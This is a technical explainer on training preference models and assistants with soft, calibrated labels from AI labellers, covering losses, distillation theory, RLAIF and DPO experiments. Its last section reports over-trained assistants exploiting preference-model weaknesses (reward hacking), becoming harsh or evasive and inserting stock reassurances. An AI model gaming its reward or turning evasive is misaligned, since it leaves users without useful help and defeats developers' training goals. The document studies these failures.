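This is temperature scaling with β in place of 1/T and the gap between grades in place of the log-odds. For each model, Kargi and Salinas fitted β to human votes comparing the other 54 models, leaving out ties. The best values varied by judge, from 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.60 for Qwen3.5-27B. A two-point gap in favour of A therefore means a probability of 0.67 with the first judge and 0.77 with the second, which is a reason to fit β separately for each labeller. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, fitting β reduced the ECE from 0.14 at β = 1 to 0.03.

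When neither the judge nor the person declared a tie, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest gaps and 85% of the time when the gap exceeded four points. Hard labels lose this information because they don't record the size of the gap.

Kargi and Salinas then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each of the 55 models, to the hard labels and again to the soft ones. They report the scores as Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With hard labels, the ratings differed from those based on human votes by 45.9 points on average, because the gaps between strong and weak models were too wide. With soft labels, the difference fell to 17.9 points, and the order of the models hardly changed. For two evenly matched models, an error of 46 points means predicting that one wins 57% of the time, and an error of 18 points means predicting 53%.

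This is the clearest evidence here that soft labels fitted to human votes produce better score gaps. But the main comparison is with hard labels, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from fitting β and how much from using soft labels at all. Each of the 55 scores also summarised about 900 comparisons, while a preference model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Kargi and Salinas warn that changing the prompts or models can invalidate the fit, so a developer who labels a new kind of data should repeat the audit.

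### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| What the audit shows | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices are closer to an even split than the labels | Overconfidence, common after post-training | Fit a temperature, which will be above 1 |
| People's choices are further from an even split than the labels | Underconfidence, for example from clamping or averaging | Fit a temperature, which will be below 1 |
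| People choose A less often than stated at every level | Bias towards the first position or the letter A | Ask in both orders, or use Platt scaling |
| The longer response gets a higher probability than people's choices justify | Bias towards length | Add a term for length, or revise the prompt |
| People's choices don't vary with the label, though raters agree with one another | The labeller lacks the judgement or knowledge | Use a better labeller, add a second one or fine-tune |
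| People's choices don't vary with the label, and raters disagree with one another | The pairs may have no generally preferred response | Keep these labels near 0.5, or clarify the principle |
| People choose A less often the higher its label is | The labeller reads the question in reverse | Rewrite the prompt and repeat the audit |
| The overall diagram is good but some topics are not | Errors in different topics cancel out | Collect more judgements and fit the topics separately |
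| The labels match expert verdicts but not ordinary raters, or the reverse | The labels fit one target and the developer is checking the other | Decide which target matters before correcting anything |
| Rescaling raises accuracy sharply | The preferred response is always listed as A, or always as B | Randomise the order and fit again |

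## Training on the probabilities

The developer trains a preference model on the labels, using each probability to set a target for the gap between the two responses' scores. The developer then trains the assistant on the preference model's scores. This second round of training can magnify any error in the gap.

### The loss for a soft label

Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference model's own probability that A is better is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). Lee and colleagues train the model with the cross-entropy loss, which for a label p is

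loss(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of ln(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). The slope of the loss is therefore

−p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the best gap d is the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)). The best gap is 0.85 for a label of 0.70 and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. A labeller that gives 0.95 where 0.70 is right therefore more than triples the gap that training aims for.

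For a hard label of 1, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every gap d, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The slope moves toward zero as the gap grows, from −0.05 at a gap of 2.94 to −0.001 at 6.9. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the same model has to fit many other pairs.

Other losses have the same optimum. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the squared difference between p and σ(d) to reproduce the share of people who prefer each response.

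The gap d matters in reinforcement learning because training to the optimum with a drift penalty of weight β adds d/β to the assistant's log-odds of writing A instead of B. If β is 0.5 and the assistant was equally likely to write either response before training, a gap of 0.85 makes A 5.4 times as likely as B, and a gap of 2.94 makes it 361 times as likely.

### Rounded and sampled hard labels

A developer can make a hard label from a probability by rounding it or by drawing at random. Rounding always turns 0.55 into 1, while a random draw turns it into 1 with probability 0.55 and into 0 otherwise.

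The difference shows up when the preference model is trained on many pairs that it can't tell apart, because it then fits the mean of their labels. For 100 such pairs with a probability of 0.55, soft labels lead to a gap of 0.20. Rounded labels have a mean of 1, so the gap has no limit. The mean of sampled labels is typically within five percentage points of 0.55. It is right on average, but about 13% of the time it falls below one half and the preference model learns the wrong order. With 10,000 pairs, the typical error shrinks to half a percentage point.

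Rounding can also reverse the order of A and B even when chance plays no part. If three similar pairs have probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the mean is 0.38, which favours B. After rounding, the labels are 1, 1 and 0, and their mean of 0.67 favours A.

A crowdworker's choice resembles a sampled label. If 55% of raters prefer A, about 55% of the labels will favour it, so a preference model that sees enough similar pairs can learn from hard labels how divided raters are. Rounding the language model's probabilities to hard labels removes its uncertainty, and training on more pairs can't restore it.

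### Why true probabilities make better labels

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains why soft labels can help the student. The student should minimise its expected loss over all inputs and outcomes. The training loss is an unbiased estimate of this expected loss whether the labels are the true probabilities or hard labels drawn from them. Menon and colleagues prove that the estimate never has higher variance with the true probabilities than with hard labels, and usually has lower variance.

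The loss on a preference pair is −ln σ(d) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − σ(d)) if it is 0. These values differ by exactly d, the score gap, so sampling the label with probability p adds a variance of p(1 − p)d² to the loss, which is 0.15 for p = 0.70 and d = 0.85. Sampling also adds noise to each training step. At the correct gap, the slope of the loss with respect to d is −0.30 seven times in ten and +0.70 three times in ten. These slopes average to zero, but each one changes the scores, whereas a soft label of 0.70 gives a slope of zero.

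The advantage depends on the teacher's probabilities being close to the true ones. Menon and colleagues bound the error of the training loss by two terms. One is a variance that shrinks with more examples. The other depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and more examples do not reduce it. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) likewise bounds the student's error by the squared error of the teacher's probabilities.

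The same trade-off applies when choosing between model and human labels. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A in each of n similar pairs, and that the model gives A a probability of 0.80. The model's labels have a squared error of 0.01 however many pairs there are. The average of n human choices, one per pair, has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, which is smaller once n exceeds 21. Hard human labels are therefore better than soft model labels only when there are enough similar pairs to average over.

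Two experiments by Menon and colleagues show that a teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well its student learns. In the first, they distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing its choices. The strongest distortions turned 0.70 into 0.95 or almost exactly 0.50. The student was most accurate with the undistorted probabilities. In the second, they used image classifiers of increasing depth to teach a small one. The deepest teachers were the most accurate, but the best student came from a 14-layer teacher, which had the best probabilities.

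Being close to the true probabilities is a stricter condition than being calibrated, since even a labeller that always gives 0.50 can be calibrated. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest that the teacher's uncertainty should mainly reflect real variation in the outcomes rather than gaps in what it has learned.

There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the theory. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) argues that the variance argument doesn't explain why the student becomes more accurate. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, the teacher's probability estimates were best at a temperature of 2, but the student did best at 3. Labels somewhat flatter than the best estimates can therefore be better for training.

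More recently, Kargi and Salinas found that ranking models also took fewer comparisons with soft labels than with hard ones, though they did not train an assistant in that experiment.

### Explaining the result in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues report that, for labels given without written reasoning, soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones. They suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. They give no figures and list the finding among strategies that helped according to their qualitative impressions. They describe the hard labels only as zeros and ones, so they probably rounded the probabilities.

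At least three other explanations are plausible. The first is that soft labels keep the score gaps small. Bai and colleagues used the same settings for all their reinforcement learning, so the larger gaps from hard labels would have had the same effect as a weaker drift penalty. If so, any softening might have helped, even if it left the labels uncalibrated. The improvement they saw from clamping supports this, because clamped labels are unlikely to be calibrated.

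Soft labels also give less weight to doubtful pairs. When two responses have equal scores, a label of 0.55 gives the loss a slope of −0.05, and rounding the label to 1 makes the slope ten times as steep. This benefit requires only that the labeller be less confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

The third explanation involves people's hard labels for helpfulness, which the preference model also learned from. Rounding the harmlessness labels could have widened the score gaps between harmless and harmful responses relative to the gaps for helpfulness, and so made the assistant harsher.

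Training on several versions of the same labels could distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what labels of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 would become in each version.

| Version | Labels | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55, 0.70, 0.95 | Everything |
| Distorted | 0.66, 0.82, 0.97 | Choices and order of confidence |
| Shuffled | 0.95, 0.55, 0.70 | Choices and overall spread of confidence |
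| Constant | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | Choices and average confidence |
| Rounded | 1, 1, 1 | Choices |

The developer would adjust the drift penalty so that all five assistants end up equally far from the starting model, then have people compare them. If the constant labels work as well as the original ones, softness is enough. If the original labels beat the constant and shuffled ones but only match the distorted ones, the order of confidence matters and the exact values don't. Calibration would be the likely cause only if the original labels also beat the distorted ones. A change of temperature would not work as the distortion, because it would multiply every gap by the same number and the adjusted penalty would largely cancel it. To test the third explanation, the developer would repeat the comparison without the helpfulness data.

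### How people rated the trained assistants

Lee and colleagues compared assistants trained on soft labels from the largest PaLM 2 model with assistants trained on human labels. The preference models and the assistants all started from the smallest PaLM 2. The baseline was an assistant before any reinforcement learning. The table shows how often people preferred the first assistant in each comparison.

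| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between model and human labels was statistically significant. For harmlessness, people judged each response separately, because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 88% of responses harmless after training on model labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline. This rating doesn't measure whether the responses were also useful, so more frequent refusals could have contributed to the 88%.

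These results show that model labels can replace human ones on such tasks, but they are weak evidence about the value of soft labels. Lee and colleagues kept the probabilities because they contain more information than hard labels, but did not report a comparison with training on rounded ones. They used the best prompt for each task. For summaries and helpfulness, that prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning first, so many of those labels were probably close to 0 or 1 anyway. The best harmlessness prompt did not ask for reasoning, and harmlessness is also the only task on which model labels clearly did better than human ones, but one case is not enough to credit the soft labels.

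The smallest PaLM 2 had low accuracy and a strong position bias as a labeller, but people still preferred the assistant trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time. Averaging its probabilities over both orders of the responses may partly explain this, because the average is near 0.50 when the labeller merely favours a position.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the preference model. In this variant, which they call direct RLAIF, the labeller grades each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the expected grade,

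expected grade = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the labeller gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the expected grade is 7.7, which a linear rescaling turns into 0.49.

When the smallest PaLM 2 was the labeller, people preferred direct RLAIF's summaries 74% of the time over the baseline's, and 60% of the time over those of the assistant that had learned from the same labeller through a preference model. On helpfulness, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the labeller and the starting assistant were the same model. The developer has to run the labeller throughout training, but no longer has to label pairs or train a preference model.

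For this reward, calibration means that equal differences in grade reflect equal differences in quality, since an expected grade such as 7.7 is not a probability. This matters because reinforcement learning weighs differences in grade against the drift penalty.

### Soft labels in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also does without a separate preference model, but it still learns from labelled pairs. It uses the assistant's own probabilities as scores:

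score of a response = β × ln(its probability now / its probability at the start)

A developer can then apply the loss for preference labels to the assistant itself. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three versions of this loss. Ordinary DPO uses hard labels. Conservative DPO uses the soft-label cross-entropy described above. The third version, which the paper introduces, multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the favoured response:

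loss(d) = −ln σ((2p − 1)d)

The table shows the slope of each loss for a pair whose soft label is 0.70.

| Score gap | Hard label | Cross-entropy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.85 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2.94 | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.09 |

The two soft-label losses start with the same slope. Cross-entropy widens the gap until the predicted probability reaches 0.85, and narrows any larger gap. The weighted loss keeps widening the gap, but more gently than a hard label would. There, the label acts as a weight rather than a target, so its exact value matters less.

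The researchers trained the smallest PaLM 2 on soft labels from an instruction-tuned version of the largest, averaged over both orders of each pair. They rounded the same labels for ordinary DPO. Because most pairs in the original datasets of summaries and helpful answers had labels near 0.50 or above 0.95, they generated new pairs with more labels in between. They also made a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, and a version of it without the most confident labels. The largest PaLM 2 then compared each assistant's responses with reference responses it had written. The table shows how often each assistant won.

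| Dataset | Hard labels | Cross-entropy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft labels with cross-entropy did worse than rounded labels on four of these five datasets, which seems to contradict Bai and colleagues. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good responses. An assistant that fits the labels well may still give the highest probability to a mediocre kind of response that was common in the data, and the researchers always had it write the most probable text.

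The researchers also tested the same assistants as predictors of preferences between plans, and cross-entropy had the best average accuracy. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like those in training to 62% when GPT-4 had written one of the plans. Constitutional AI uses soft labels to train a preference model, which predicts preferences, so the poor results on writing don't directly apply to it. Its preference model also learns from helpfulness and harmlessness data together. When the researchers combined these two datasets, cross-entropy beat hard labels on both helpfulness (72.7% against 71.6%) and harmlessness (72.4% against 70.3%).

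The evidence is limited because the same model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the winning method may partly have learned that model's quirks. Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points are uncertain. But the three methods ranked in the same order on the plans for two Gemma models. The weighted method was no more robust to wrong labels than ordinary DPO. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, its win rate on the plans fell by 4.4 points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary DPO. They did not check the labels' calibration, so we can't tell from this experiment whether better-calibrated labels would have changed the results.

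### Why calibrated labels do not prevent over-training

As reinforcement learning changes the assistant, its responses become less like those that the labeller compared, so the preference model has to score unfamiliar kinds of response. Lee and colleagues call a preference model in this situation "stale". Liu and colleagues warn that the assistant may then exploit the preference model's weaknesses instead of improving.

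In Constitutional AI, over-trained assistants responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth.

Calibration on the first batch of responses can't rule this out, because it is an average over that batch. Suppose 1% of the first responses are of a kind that the preference model gives a 90% probability of being better than an ordinary response, when the right figure is 50%. In comparisons between the assistant's responses and ordinary ones, this adds only 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 to the calibration error, too little for an audit of reasonable size to detect. But a 90% probability corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, when the gap should be zero. With β = 0.5, reinforcement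 learning multiplies the odds of such responses by 81, which raises their share from 1% to 45%. The same mistake then adds 0.18 to the calibration error.

Stock phrases can spread even if every label is correct. A reassuring sentence may slightly improve an individual answer, so that 55% of readers prefer the version that contains it. With a weak penalty of β = 0.05, the resulting reward gap of 0.20 is enough to raise the share of answers with that sentence from 5% to 74%. People who read many of these answers will find them formulaic, but the labels don't capture this because each one compares two responses to a single prompt.

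Reinforcement learning also moves the assistant towards the highest scores, where there is the least evidence. A random sample of 700 responses contains only about seven from the top 1%. Bai and colleagues note that preference models become less calibrated at high values.

A score can be especially misleading when a developer reads it as a probability about a single response. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a preference model trained on 26 million pairs and converted its scores to probabilities. Of the answers given a probability of 0.90, only 47% were correct. This is partly expected because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

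Over-training also affects assistants that learn from people's labels. In Constitutional AI, the assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness received worse harmlessness ratings late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become more and more evasive.

A developer can limit the drift by using a stronger penalty or stopping training earlier. They can also label pairs from the current assistant, repeat the audit on them and train a new preference model, though Lee and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of time. Direct RLAIF avoids the stale preference model, but the assistant then learns to exploit the labeller's errors, and the labeller may be poorly calibrated on responses unlike any it has judged. None of these measures helps if the principle rewards harshness, which is why Bai and colleagues reworded some of their principles.
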